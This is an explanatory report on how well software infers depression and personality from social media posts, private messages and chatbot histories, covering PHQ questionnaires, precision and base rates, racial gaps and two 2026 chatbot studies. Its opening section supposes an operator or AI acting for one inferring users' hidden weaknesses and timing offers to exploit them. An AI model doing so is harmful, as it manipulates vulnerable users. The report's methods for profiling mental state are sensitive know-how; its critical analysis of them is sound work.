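# Inferring mental health from chat logs: accuracy, legal protection and the risk of manipulation

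## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Mental health inference means using software to estimate someone's psychological state or traits from things they wrote, said or did for another reason. The target may be depression, a personality trait or the risk of a psychiatric crisis. Researchers in the wider field, often called digital phenotyping, have used phone sensors, social media posts and recorded speech. Chatbots add long private conversations in which people explain themselves, which those sources mostly lack. Whoever runs the service (the operator) stores these conversations.

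Take an invented example. At twenty past four in the morning, someone types this to a general-purpose chatbot:

> Can you write a text to my sister saying I can't come on Saturday? Say it's work. I've cancelled on her three times now, I always do this. I used to love her kids' parties and now I can't face the noise. Keep it short, I'm wiped out. I've been awake since 4 every day this week and dinner was cereal again.

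The message touches on sleep, tiredness, eating, lost pleasure and self-reproach, all of which the standard depression questionnaires cover. A friend reading it might worry, even though it doesn't mention depression or mood. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can also connect it to depression. Both could be wrong, because a new baby, a thyroid problem or a bereavement would explain the message about as well. A reader could guess other things from the same lines too, such as that the writer is an introvert.

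A disclosure is something the writer stated about themselves, such as that they have woken at four all week or have cancelled three times. An inference is a conclusion about them that they did not state, such as "probably depressed". Either can be sensitive. "I take antidepressants" is a revealing disclosure, but "this person is depressed" is still an inference from it, because doctors also prescribe those drugs for other conditions. People have some control over what they disclose but much less over what others conclude from it, and they may never learn that anyone drew the conclusion.

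The worry is that an operator, or an AI system acting for one, could find a weakness that a user never chose to reveal and then exploit it. This requires an informative inference, meaning one that is better than a guess. Someone must also keep the inference or pass it on, typically in a profile, which is a stored set of facts and inferences about one person. Finally, someone must use it against that person's interests, for example by timing an offer for when they are least able to refuse.

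Each step needs its own evidence. Researchers can show that a chat history (all the stored conversations between one user and a chatbot) contains information about depression by comparing a model's guesses with questionnaire answers, but this does not show that any company runs such a model. A leaked database of users' moods would not show that anyone can use it to influence them. Inference is also not always needed, because a user who typed "I take antidepressants" has already supplied the information, however inaccurate the models are. Wrong inferences can also do harm if an employer or insurer acts on them.

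### What the questionnaires measure

Most accuracy studies compare their inferences with scores on a questionnaire, usually the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 for depression. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested the nine-item form on 6,000 clinic patients. Respondents rate how often, over the past two weeks, they have been bothered by nine problems: little interest or pleasure in things, low mood, too little or too much sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, unusually slow or restless movement, and thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, for a total of 0 to 27. Mild symptoms start at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20, and researchers usually use 10 as the cutoff.

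The PHQ-8 leaves out the PHQ-9's item on self-harm, so its maximum score is 24. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a set of simulated counselling sessions for testing software, gets its PHQ-8 scores by dropping that item from real PHQ-9 answers. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, describe the two forms as performing almost identically.

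A score of 10 is not enough for a diagnosis. Kroenke and colleagues say a clinician should first rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a past manic episode. In their study, mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients without seeing their scores. Of the 103 who had scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a lesser depressive disorder and 33 had neither.

Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, found a similar gap in a larger pool of 44 studies and 9,242 people. In that pool, 24.6% scored at least 10, while 12.1% had major depression when a trained interviewer assessed them. The score doesn't account for how far the symptoms disrupt a person's life or whether another illness explains them, and screening cut-offs are deliberately set to include more people than have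 the disorder. At this cut-off, a model that reproduced everybody's PHQ-9 score perfectly would still identify about twice as many people as have major depression.

A PHQ-8 score can also go out of date, because it covers only two weeks. A chat history may cover two years, and the word "depressed" can stay in a profile for more than two years after the episode ends. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the PHQ-8 as a measure of recent symptom severity.

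Personality is usually measured on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to worry and distress). Everyone has a position on each scale, so there is nothing to diagnose. A common short questionnaire has two or three items per trait and asks people how far they agree with descriptions such as "is reserved" or "gets nervous easily". Its scores are rough. In *Personality Traits and Further Training*, a study that used it, Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer a trait's items consistently, ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.66 for extraversion. When a model's prediction differs from a score like this, the error may lie partly in the score.

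Personality scores drift a fair amount over the years, so an old inference about someone's personality is still useful, but less so than a recent one. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, scores taken six years apart correlated at 0.56 on average, where 1 would mean that the students kept their relative positions exactly and 0 that the early scores did not predict the later ones. People also generally become more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic with age, according to research reviewed in *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*. Laypeople nevertheless tend to think of personality as fixed, and those surveyed in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* put all of the Big Five traits among the seven most stable of 25 aspects of a person's life.

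### How software gets from text to a score

The older method counts words. A program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) sorts words into categories such as pronouns, negations and anxiety. In the message to the chatbot above, eight of the 62 words are "my", "I" or a contraction of "I", and researchers class "always" as an absolutist word. One message is far too little to go on, so the program pools everything a person typed and works out the rate of each category. A statistical model, logistic regression, then multiplies each rate x by a weight b, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of scoring 10 or more:

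probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The computer finds the weights that best fit the questionnaire results of a group of people. Sehgal and colleagues did this with ChatGPT histories donated by 766 people. They penalized large weights to reduce fitting to chance patterns in the sample, and tested each version on people left out of the fitting. The method is easy to inspect, but it ignores most of the meaning, so it treats "I can't face the noise" and "I can't find the noise setting" as nearly the same.

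The newer method is to give a language model the text and ask it to fill in the questionnaire on the person's behalf. This needs no fitting, but someone still has to choose the model, the prompt and the answer format. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 models with various prompts and scoring rules into 880 "raters" and ran each on the same 189 interviews.

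One of those choices is whether the model may infer symptoms from indirect cues such as tone or must count only symptoms that the person disclosed. The stricter instruction lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. Lin also reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". This should not have mattered, but it changed the share flagged by a median of 21 points.

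Developers can also train a language model further on conversations paired with known scores, as in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026). Researchers infer personality in a similar way, using Big Five items instead of symptoms. Personality scores have no cut-off, so researchers report how closely inferred scores correlate with self-reported ones. A model can be consistent without being accurate. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) got nearly the same scores from repeated runs, but the correlation with people's own answers never exceeded 0.27.

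### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what someone looking at a list of flagged names needs to know. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole group who have the condition.

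Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed, and a test has 70% sensitivity and 75% specificity. It flags 70 of the 100 depressed people and wrongly flags a quarter of the other 900, which is 225 people.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 70 | 225 | 295 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 675 | 705 |

Precision is 70 out of 295, or about 24%, so roughly three flags in four are wrong. Yet a flagged person is more than twice as likely to be depressed as someone picked at random. The test is informative and unreliable at the same time. The general formula is:

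precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate differs a lot between a research sample and the public. In a 2006 telephone survey of 198,678 American adults, reported in *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009), 8.6% scored 10 or more. About a quarter of the ChatGPT users whom Sehgal and colleagues recruited did. The same imaginary test would have a precision of about 21% in the telephone sample and 49% among the ChatGPT users. Precision measured in a study that recruited many people with symptoms therefore tends to be higher than it would be among the public.

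Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. Negeri and colleagues pooled studies that checked the PHQ-9 against interviews designed for clinicians. For major depression, a cut-off of 10 gave 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Lowering it to 5 raised sensitivity to 98% but reduced specificity to 53%, while raising it to 15 gave 52% sensitivity and 96% specificity. The best cut-off depends on whether a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. Choosing the cut-off that performs best in one's own data is risky because most studies are small. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the optimal value ranged from 3 to 18 across 100 studies.

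AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) takes every cut-off into account, so nobody has to choose one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PHQ-9 scores average about 13 among people with major depression and 4 among everyone else, with some overlap, and Negeri and colleagues put the questionnaire's AUROC at 0.90 against those same interviews. The imaginary test would have an AUROC of about 0.8 if the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, which sounds much better than saying that three in four of its flags are wrong.

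AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it can't show how many people a model will flag. Two of the models in Lin's study had typical AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, one model would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, a precision of about 67%. The other would flag 80 and miss one of the 30, a precision of about 36%.

The accuracy a tool needs depends on who is using the result. A clinic that flags 225 people who aren't depressed wastes appointments and alarms some of them. An advertiser looking for people in low spirits loses very little money on the same mistakes, and may be glad of an audience in which 24% are depressed instead of 10%. Poor precision is therefore a good reason for doctors not to rely on a tool, but it may not stop others from using it.

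## Posts and private messages compared with questionnaires or medical records

Social media gave researchers a large supply of everyday writing to compare with questionnaires years before chatbots did. In *Predicting depression via social media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) recruited 476 Twitter users through a crowdsourcing site, gave them a depression questionnaire and asked those with a history of depression when it had begun. A classifier that used their words and behaviour on Twitter from before the onset was right about 70% of the time. According to *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter*, a later study of tweets, De Choudhury's group found that before a depressive episode people became less socially active, expressed more negative emotion and wrote more about relationships, medical worries and religion.

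Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, used doctors' diagnoses instead of a questionnaire to identify depression. They studied 683 emergency department patients who shared their Facebook posts and medical records, including 114 with a recorded diagnosis of depression. Using only posts from before the first diagnosis, their model reached an AUROC of 0.69, or 0.72 when limited to the last six months of those posts. Both results are well above chance, but well below the 0.90 that the PHQ-9 reaches against clinical interviews. The results aren't strictly comparable with the PHQ-9's because medical records miss people whom no doctor has diagnosed, so some of the model's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

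The best-known early result on personality came from Facebook likes. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from likes correlated with people's own answers at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for the judgments of a Facebook friend, who answered a much shorter form. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 means that when the model puts someone in the upper half of the group for a trait, there is about a 69% chance that their own answers put them there too, compared with 50% for guessing.

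Later work on depression grew quickly, but much of it used weaker evidence of who was depressed. Some researchers searched for tweets such as "I was diagnosed with depression today" and compared the people who wrote them with other users. A model trained this way may partly learn to recognise people who talk about depression in public. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, excluded 253 studies because they lacked a clinical diagnosis or a PHQ-9 score, leaving 15 models from 11 studies. The pooled correlation between prediction and label was 0.61, but the reviewers used only the best model from each dataset, and results varied so much that the correlation in a new study could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.85. Predictions correlated more strongly with clinicians' diagnoses (0.69) than with questionnaires (0.50).

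The largest study in that review covered the social media posts of 749 people, 9.2% of whom were depressed. It reported 57% sensitivity and 77% specificity. Those figures imply a precision of about 20%, meaning that about four in five people flagged were not depressed.

Reviewers don't agree on which methods work best. Zhang and colleagues found that models using embeddings, which represent words and sentences as lists of numbers that capture some of their meaning, clearly beat models using older features such as word counts. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, another meta-analysis, found the reverse, with a pooled accuracy of 86% for word-list methods and 74% for more complex or hybrid ones. The datasets behind these averages differ so much that neither ranking is very reliable. The second review's comparison of settings is more useful here, because most posts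 and messages aren't answers to direct questions about mood. Accuracy was 84% in structured clinical interviews but 70% in free-form conversations between patients and therapists, probably because direct questions bring out clearer answers.

### Words that go with depression

The best-studied marker of depression is the first-person singular ("I", "me" and "my"). Researchers first reported in 1981 that depressed people use it more in speech, according to *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018). The usual explanation is that depression turns attention inward. Other markers are negative emotion words and absolutist words such as "completely", "every" and "nothing", which suggest all-or-nothing thinking. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, adds swearing, negations, tentative words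 such as "maybe" and less use of "he" and "she".

These differences are real on average but tell us very little about one person. In 2019, Tackman and colleagues pooled data from several laboratories and found a correlation of about 0.10 between depression and use of "I". *KUCST@LT-EDI-ACL2022* (2022), a paper on detecting depression in posts, describes this correlation as small but reliable. At that strength, someone in the upper half for saying "I" has about a 53% chance of being in the upper half for depression.

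The markers also aren't specific to depression. In the forum study that made absolutist words well known, those words were also more common in forums on anxiety and suicidal thoughts than in forums on asthma, diabetes or cancer. The subject matters a great deal too. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* found the markers in people's stories about bad events but not in their stories about good ones, and left open whether they reflect depression or a general tendency to negative feelings. In the invented message, the person who wanted to get out of a party on Saturday used "I" and "my" a lot, but anyone making excuses to a sister would do the same.

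A model that adds up hundreds of weak signals over many posts can predict mental health noticeably better than any single marker, provided that the signals mean the same thing in the people it is used on as in the people it was trained on. The signals did not carry the same meaning for at least one large group of users.

### Weaker predictions for Black users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared Facebook status updates with scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, for 868 Americans, half Black and half White, matched for age and gender. White participants with more severe symptoms used "I" more. Black participants used "I" more overall, but their use of it was not related to symptom severity. Five clusters of negative words, including those about worthlessness and not belonging, were also associated with depression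 only in White participants.

The team then trained separate models on each group's posts and tested both models on people whom they had held out of the training. The correlations with PHQ-9 scores were:

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

When a model places someone in the upper half of scores, a correlation of 0.39 gives it about a 63% chance of being right, and 0.13 gives 54%, which is close to a coin toss. Rai and colleagues used similar amounts of text from both groups, and training on Black users' posts didn't improve predictions for Black users at all. The usual remedy for such a gap is to train on more people from the neglected group.

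Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals, or may show in markers they didn't examine, such as tone of voice. Two published replies objected to the first idea. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, pointed out that Facebook posts are public. People who face prejudice have good reason to keep signs of mental illness out of them, and might reveal more in text messages, therapy or conversations with a chatbot. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, argued that Rai and colleagues had used a small, older language model in a way that limits its performance. Wang also found it odd that models trained on Black users' posts did better on White users, and said Rai and colleagues' paper lacked the details needed to explain this.

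Given both replies, the stronger claim that there is nothing to find looks premature. But neither reply shows that the tools Rai and colleagues tested work well for Black users. A developer who reports one accuracy figure from a mostly White sample may be describing a tool that hardly works for them.

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) addressed both of the critics' complaints by using transcripts of clinical interviews instead of public posts and including a newer model, GPT-4o-mini. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. By contrast, an older model that the team trained on the interviews detected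 71% of the White participants with depression, 46% of the African American ones and none of the Hispanic ones.

The gap between groups can change direction with the model and the setting. But only nine African American and three Hispanic participants had depression, so a few different answers would have changed these numbers a lot. Telling GPT-4o-mini to treat everyone equally regardless of race did not reliably narrow the differences. Nobody can currently assume that a newer model has fixed the problem, or predict which group it will serve worst.

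### Inference without special training

Researchers trained most of the models described above on data from people whose questionnaire answers or diagnoses they already had. Collecting such data takes months, and a model trained to predict depression can't predict neuroticism. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that in 2023 researchers began asking general-purpose language models to make such predictions with few examples or none. Anyone who has a person's messages can now ask for a guess about depression, personality or almost anything else by changing a sentence in the prompt.

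*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that language models can infer personal attributes from online posts. The models read comments by 520 Reddit users and guessed eight attributes, including location, income, age and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it took a small fraction of the time and cost that people needed. A passing remark about a local road junction or a school tradition was often enough. But none of the eight attributes was a psychological state, and human readers of the same comments supplied the answers counted as correct. The study therefore showed that a model can find what a careful reader could, but not whether a careful reader could find depression.

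In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Facebook status updates of 1,000 people and compared the models' personality ratings with the people's own Big Five scores. The average correlation was 0.29, though the models had not been trained for the task. This is about half the correlation researchers got from Facebook likes in 2015, when they had tens of thousands of completed questionnaires to learn from. On several traits, the models were more accurate for women and younger people.

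Personality has proved harder to infer from real conversations. Zhu and colleagues had three models rate personality from interviews in which 518 adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the ratings with a ten-item questionnaire from the same session. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any of the other four traits. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't make them more accurate. Giving them about 1,000 words instead of 100 did, but giving them the full interview didn't help further. Such a short questionnaire measures personality only roughly, which explains some of the shortfall, but a better one would not turn correlations near zero into strong ones.

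Zhu's results show why small errors in other studies don't necessarily mean that a model can tell people apart. On the individual questionnaire items, DeepSeek often had the smallest errors of the three models but also the weakest correlations. Its guesses were close to people's answers but gave almost no information about how people differed.

### Private messages from 80 adolescents

Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) examined that problem with much richer data in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*. Eighty adolescents aged 12 to 18 donated their private Instagram messages, about 2.41 million in total, and answered eight questionnaires. They came from a larger pediatric-clinic study of depression and suicide risk that deliberately recruited many young people at high risk. About half of the 80 were Black. The typical archive covered two years and 48 conversation partners, and the participants had written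 just under a third of the messages.

The eight questionnaires measured experiences connected with depression, such as bullying, poor sleep and a sense of belonging, but not depression itself. They covered the past month, so the models received only messages from the 30 days before each participant answered. The team used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to keep the messages on secure machines. These models had 8 to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models might do better.

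The team tried several ways of finding relevant messages, and search worked best. A plain search used the questionnaire's own wording, which teenagers rarely use with each other. In the improved version, a model first turned each question into phrases that might appear in a chat, such as a mention of going to bed and still being awake hours later. This raised exact matches on individual questions about negative peer experiences from 62% to 75%. The table gives the results of the improved search when the models estimated a whole questionnaire score, averaged over all ten.

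| Questionnaire | Closeness | Same quarter of the scale | Correlation | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking about mental health online | 82% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 87% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Negative peer experiences | 92% | 90% | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Sleep disturbance | 74% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Belonging | 76% | 31% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | 51% | −0.14 | 0.45 |
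| Support from friends | 69% | 26% | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| Problematic internet use | 74% | 36% | −0.23 | 0.55 |

Closeness is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the whole scale. Spread is the ratio of the variation in predicted scores to the variation in real scores, so 1 means they varied equally. With about 80 participants, chance alone can easily produce correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so the negative correlations are best read as no relationship.

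The models seem to do well on closeness for every measure, but a model can do so without telling people apart. Suppose that five teenagers score 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that gives all five a 3 is wrong by 0.6 points on average, which is 15% of the scale, so its closeness is 85%. The result for comparing oneself with others is similar, with 83% closeness but less than half of the real variation and no useful correlation. Such scores would not help an operator pick out the most insecure users. High agreement can also mislead. The models put 90% of participants in the right quarter of the scale for negative peer experiences, yet the correlation was only 0.27, which suggests that most participants were in the same quarter.

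To see where the errors came from, Ding and colleagues analysed 204 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers. Half came from predictions with small errors and half from predictions with large ones. A trace doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer, but it does show which messages the model cited. The models did best on questions about things that can happen in a message, such as blocking, insults and talk of self-harm. The main difficulty was working out whom these concerned. One model combined a participant's replies to friends' disclosures with other mentions of suicidal thoughts and predicted a score of 3.5 out of 4 for talking about mental health, when the participant's own score was 0.

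The models made a different kind of error when predicting feelings. One predicted a support score of 3.8 out of 4 based on messages in which friends listened and offered practical help, but the participant had scored 0. Another gave little weight to several supportive exchanges and predicted 0 for someone who had scored 3.2. A third predicted the maximum of 7 for belonging, based on affectionate emojis and frequent chats, for a participant who had scored 2. Messages can show that a friend offered support but not whether the support helped, and someone may receive many kind messages because they are going through a hard time.

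The models also treated a lack of messages about a problem as evidence that the person did not have it, even though the prompt allowed them to answer that there was too little information. One model found no message linking social media to anxiety or withdrawal and predicted a score of 0 for problematic internet use. The real score was 3.33 out of 4. Doubts expressed in a reasoning trace often made no difference to the score that followed.

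Improving the search didn't solve this, and for support it lowered closeness from 73% to 69%. Ding and colleagues conclude that the messages limit the results as well as the models, because a model can't recover feelings that people didn't write down.

That explanation is persuasive for belonging, where the questions are directly about how people felt. It is less persuasive for support, because four of the five questions are about how often a friend posted or messaged to help, listen or show that the participant could count on them, and these are mostly events. The mismatch could also come from support on other platforms, or from participants who forgot or never noticed a friend's efforts. Discrimination was also measured by whether people *felt* discriminated against, yet it was one of the models' better results. The distinction between visible events and private feelings therefore explains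 much of the pattern, but not all of it.

The study had no depression score, so it didn't measure how well private messages reveal depression. Its results do suggest that the least trustworthy inferences are those about how someone experienced events when the person never said. Ding and colleagues propose that software should show people the relevant messages and ask how they felt. Unlike an Instagram archive, a chatbot can ask questions, and its users often explain their feelings without being asked.

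## Chatbot histories compared with questionnaires

Two large studies from 2026 compared people's chatbot conversations with their scores on a depression questionnaire and got very different results. A model that analysed ordinary ChatGPT histories was only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.591. A model that analysed conversations with a mental-health chatbot reached 0.88. Most people's chat histories are probably closer to the first kind, so it matters whether the first model did badly because ordinary histories contain little information about depression or because the model was too simple to find that information.

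### Ordinary ChatGPT histories

Sehgal and colleagues recruited 766 people in the US, UK and Canada who used ChatGPT at least once a week. They donated their histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and filled in the PHQ-8. A typical participant had about 106 conversations and had been active in 13 different months. On the PHQ-8, 195 people (25.5%) scored 10 or more. The two groups used ChatGPT differently:

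| Average per person | Scored below 10 | Scored 10 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| First-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |
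| Absolutist words per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The night-time and word figures are simple counts. The others depend on how GPT-4o-mini sorted the conversations, and Sehgal and colleagues describe its labels as exploratory and unvalidated.

The higher and lower scorers overlap heavily. Even among the higher scorers, about 94% of conversations were about something other than mental health. If night use followed a bell curve in each group, a random higher scorer would have a larger share of their conversations at night than a random lower scorer only about 60% of the time. Insomnia, shift work and caring for a relative can also lead people to use a chatbot at night.

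To predict who had scored 10 or more, the team used only language: word categories, single words and automatically detected topics. The best version used the LIWC word categories in people's own messages. Its sensitivity was 0.487 and its precision 0.341. In numbers of people, that is roughly:

| | Scored 10 or more | Scored below 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 184 | 279 |
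| Not flagged | 100 | 387 | 487 |

About two in three of the model's flags were wrong, and it missed just over half of the people who had scored 10 or more. A flag raised the chance that someone had scored that high from 25.5% to 34.1%, and the absence of a flag lowered it to about 21%. Sehgal and colleagues reasonably concluded that this was too weak for screening.

Earlier research in other settings found that depressed people tended to use "he" and "she" less. In the ChatGPT histories, these pronouns were the word category in users' own messages most strongly associated with higher scores, and "her" was the single word most strongly associated with them, probably because people bring ChatGPT their problems with partners, relatives and friends. The correlation was only 0.19, but because it runs opposite to the earlier finding, a model trained on posts or interviews may misread chat logs.

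Deleting users' messages from a chat log doesn't remove all the information about depression, because ChatGPT's replies also contain some. Words such as "things", "really" and "trying" were more common in its replies to higher scorers, with correlations slightly stronger than those for any single word that users typed. This doesn't show that ChatGPT had identified who was depressed, since its replies depend on what people ask, and higher scorers asked for support more often. ChatGPT also agreed more uncritically with higher scorers, but that difference largely disappeared once the team adjusted for topic, the version of ChatGPT and the users' characteristics.

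The PHQ-8 covers only two weeks, so the team repeated the group comparisons on conversations from the last 14 days before the survey. The typical participant with any conversations in that period had seven. The share of conversations about mental health was still about twice as high among higher scorers (6.7% against 3.2%), and the night-time difference also remained. The differences in first-person and absolutist words shrank enough that chance could explain them. When there is little text, what people talk about and when they talk may therefore be more useful than word counts, although the team didn't test a prediction model on those shorter periods.

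### Conversations with a mental-health chatbot

The better result comes from Ash, a chatbot built to draw on established therapies such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues report it in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*. They all work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and own equity in it. The company has a commercial interest in estimating symptoms this way, and outsiders can't check the result because neither the conversations nor the code is public.

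The team used data from 3,953 people who completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash and then exchanged at least ten messages in the first week. The typical conversation history was 80 messages long. The team kept back 420 users for choosing between versions of the model and another 422 for the final test, which left 3,111 for training. They built the model in five steps:

1. They took Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. They replaced the part that picks the next word with one that gives a single number, the estimated PHQ-9 score.
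2. They ran each training user's first week of conversation through the model, including Ash's replies. The training software compared the estimates with the real scores and repeatedly adjusted a set of added parameters to make the errors smaller.
3. Few of the training users had low scores, so the team asked a stronger general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate scores for users who had no questionnaire result. They added the 521 people whom it placed below 10 to the training data, with the estimates standing in for real scores.
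4. They trained the model again on the enlarged set and used it to estimate scores for another 1,892 users at all levels of severity. After training on these estimates too, they used the improved model to redo them and trained once more. The training set now had 5,524 users.
5. They trained another version that gave more weight to errors at the rarer levels of severity, and averaged the two versions' estimates.

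The first two steps produced an AUROC of 0.87, and the later steps raised it to 0.88. They mainly helped by making errors smaller at the less common levels of severity.

All 422 people in the final test had real questionnaire scores. The model's estimates were off by an average of 4 points on the 27-point scale. At the cut-off of 10, its sensitivity was 0.92 and its specificity 0.64. It correctly flagged about 312 of the 339 people who had scored 10 or more and wrongly flagged about 30 of the 83 who had scored lower. Its precision was 91%, but flagging every user would have given 80%, because most people who come to Ash have at least moderate symptoms.

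The estimates also bunched towards the middle of the scale. The model put only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the right severity band and placed ten in the moderate band or higher. It rated 40% of the people with severe symptoms as severe. Its average error of 4 points is close to the 5-point change that clinicians generally consider meaningful, so the model isn't yet a good way to tell whether one person is getting better or worse.

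Some of the apparent errors may come from the questionnaires. The team had Claude Opus 4.8 compare 750 training users' scores with their conversations. It classified 10% of the conversations as contradicting the score, and the share was a third among people in the minimal band. A quarter of the people in that band had answered zero to every question, which could mean that they felt fine or that they clicked through without reading. The check is partly circular because it relies on one language model's reading of a conversation to decide whether people's answers were wrong, and the accuracy of such readings is itself in doubt.

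Ash's precision would be lower in a group where depression is less common. Suppose that its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same among 1,000 people, 100 of whom would score 10 or more. The model would flag 92 of those 100 and 324 of the other 900, so its precision would be about 22%. Assuming the same sensitivity and specificity is generous, because most of the 1,000 people would not be using a chatbot to talk about how they feel.

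The operator could also choose a stricter cut-off. If the model's estimates followed bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a cut-off with 95% specificity would flag about 51 of the 100 depressed people and 45 of the others. Slightly more than half of the flags would be right, but the operator would miss about half of the people with depression.

### Why the results are so far apart

The two studies differed in so many ways that nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed to the gap between 0.591 and 0.88.

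The most obvious difference is what people talk about. People go to Ash to talk about their mood, sleep and worries, while the ChatGPT model had to find signs of depression in histories full of work questions, recipes and travel plans. A similar effect appears in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024). The inferred traits correlated with people's own answers at 0.44 on average when the chatbot was instructed to draw out information about personality, but at only 0.25 and 0.13 in two other set-ups without that goal.

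The methods were also very unequal. Sehgal and colleagues counted words and trained their models on fewer than 766 people at a time. Slingshot's model could use word order and meaning, and was trained on data from several times as many people. It should therefore be better at telling a user's own troubles from someone else's, though Ding and colleagues found that language models still confused the two in teenagers' messages.

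The mix of people could raise or lower the result. Nearly 59% of Ash users scored 15 or more, and severe symptoms should be easier to spot. But most of the low scorers had mild rather than minimal symptoms, which put them close to the cut-off and made them harder to separate from the people above it. People who seek out a mental-health chatbot, complete its questionnaire and keep talking may also be unusually open about how they feel.

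The timing of the questionnaire also differed. The ChatGPT histories usually went back more than a year, while the questionnaire score covered two weeks, so much of the text came from periods when the person may have felt quite different. Ash users answered the PHQ-9 shortly before the conversations that the model analysed. This makes the comparison between text and score fairer, but it may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice, because someone who has just answered questions about sleep, appetite and guilt may be more likely to bring them up.

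If Ash had access to the questionnaire answers, its replies could also have contained hints of them, and the model processed those replies. Tieleman and colleagues cite earlier work showing a similar leak, in which many models tested on a standard set of depression interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions rather than the participants' own words. Testing the model on people who chat for a week before filling in the questionnaire would remove much of this doubt.

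### Why 0.591 is not a ceiling

A better model could probably score above 0.591 on the same histories. Sehgal and colleagues left the time of day and GPT-4o-mini's labels for loneliness and self-blame out of their predictions, although all of these differed between the groups. They used a language model to sort conversations but not to estimate anyone's PHQ-8 score.

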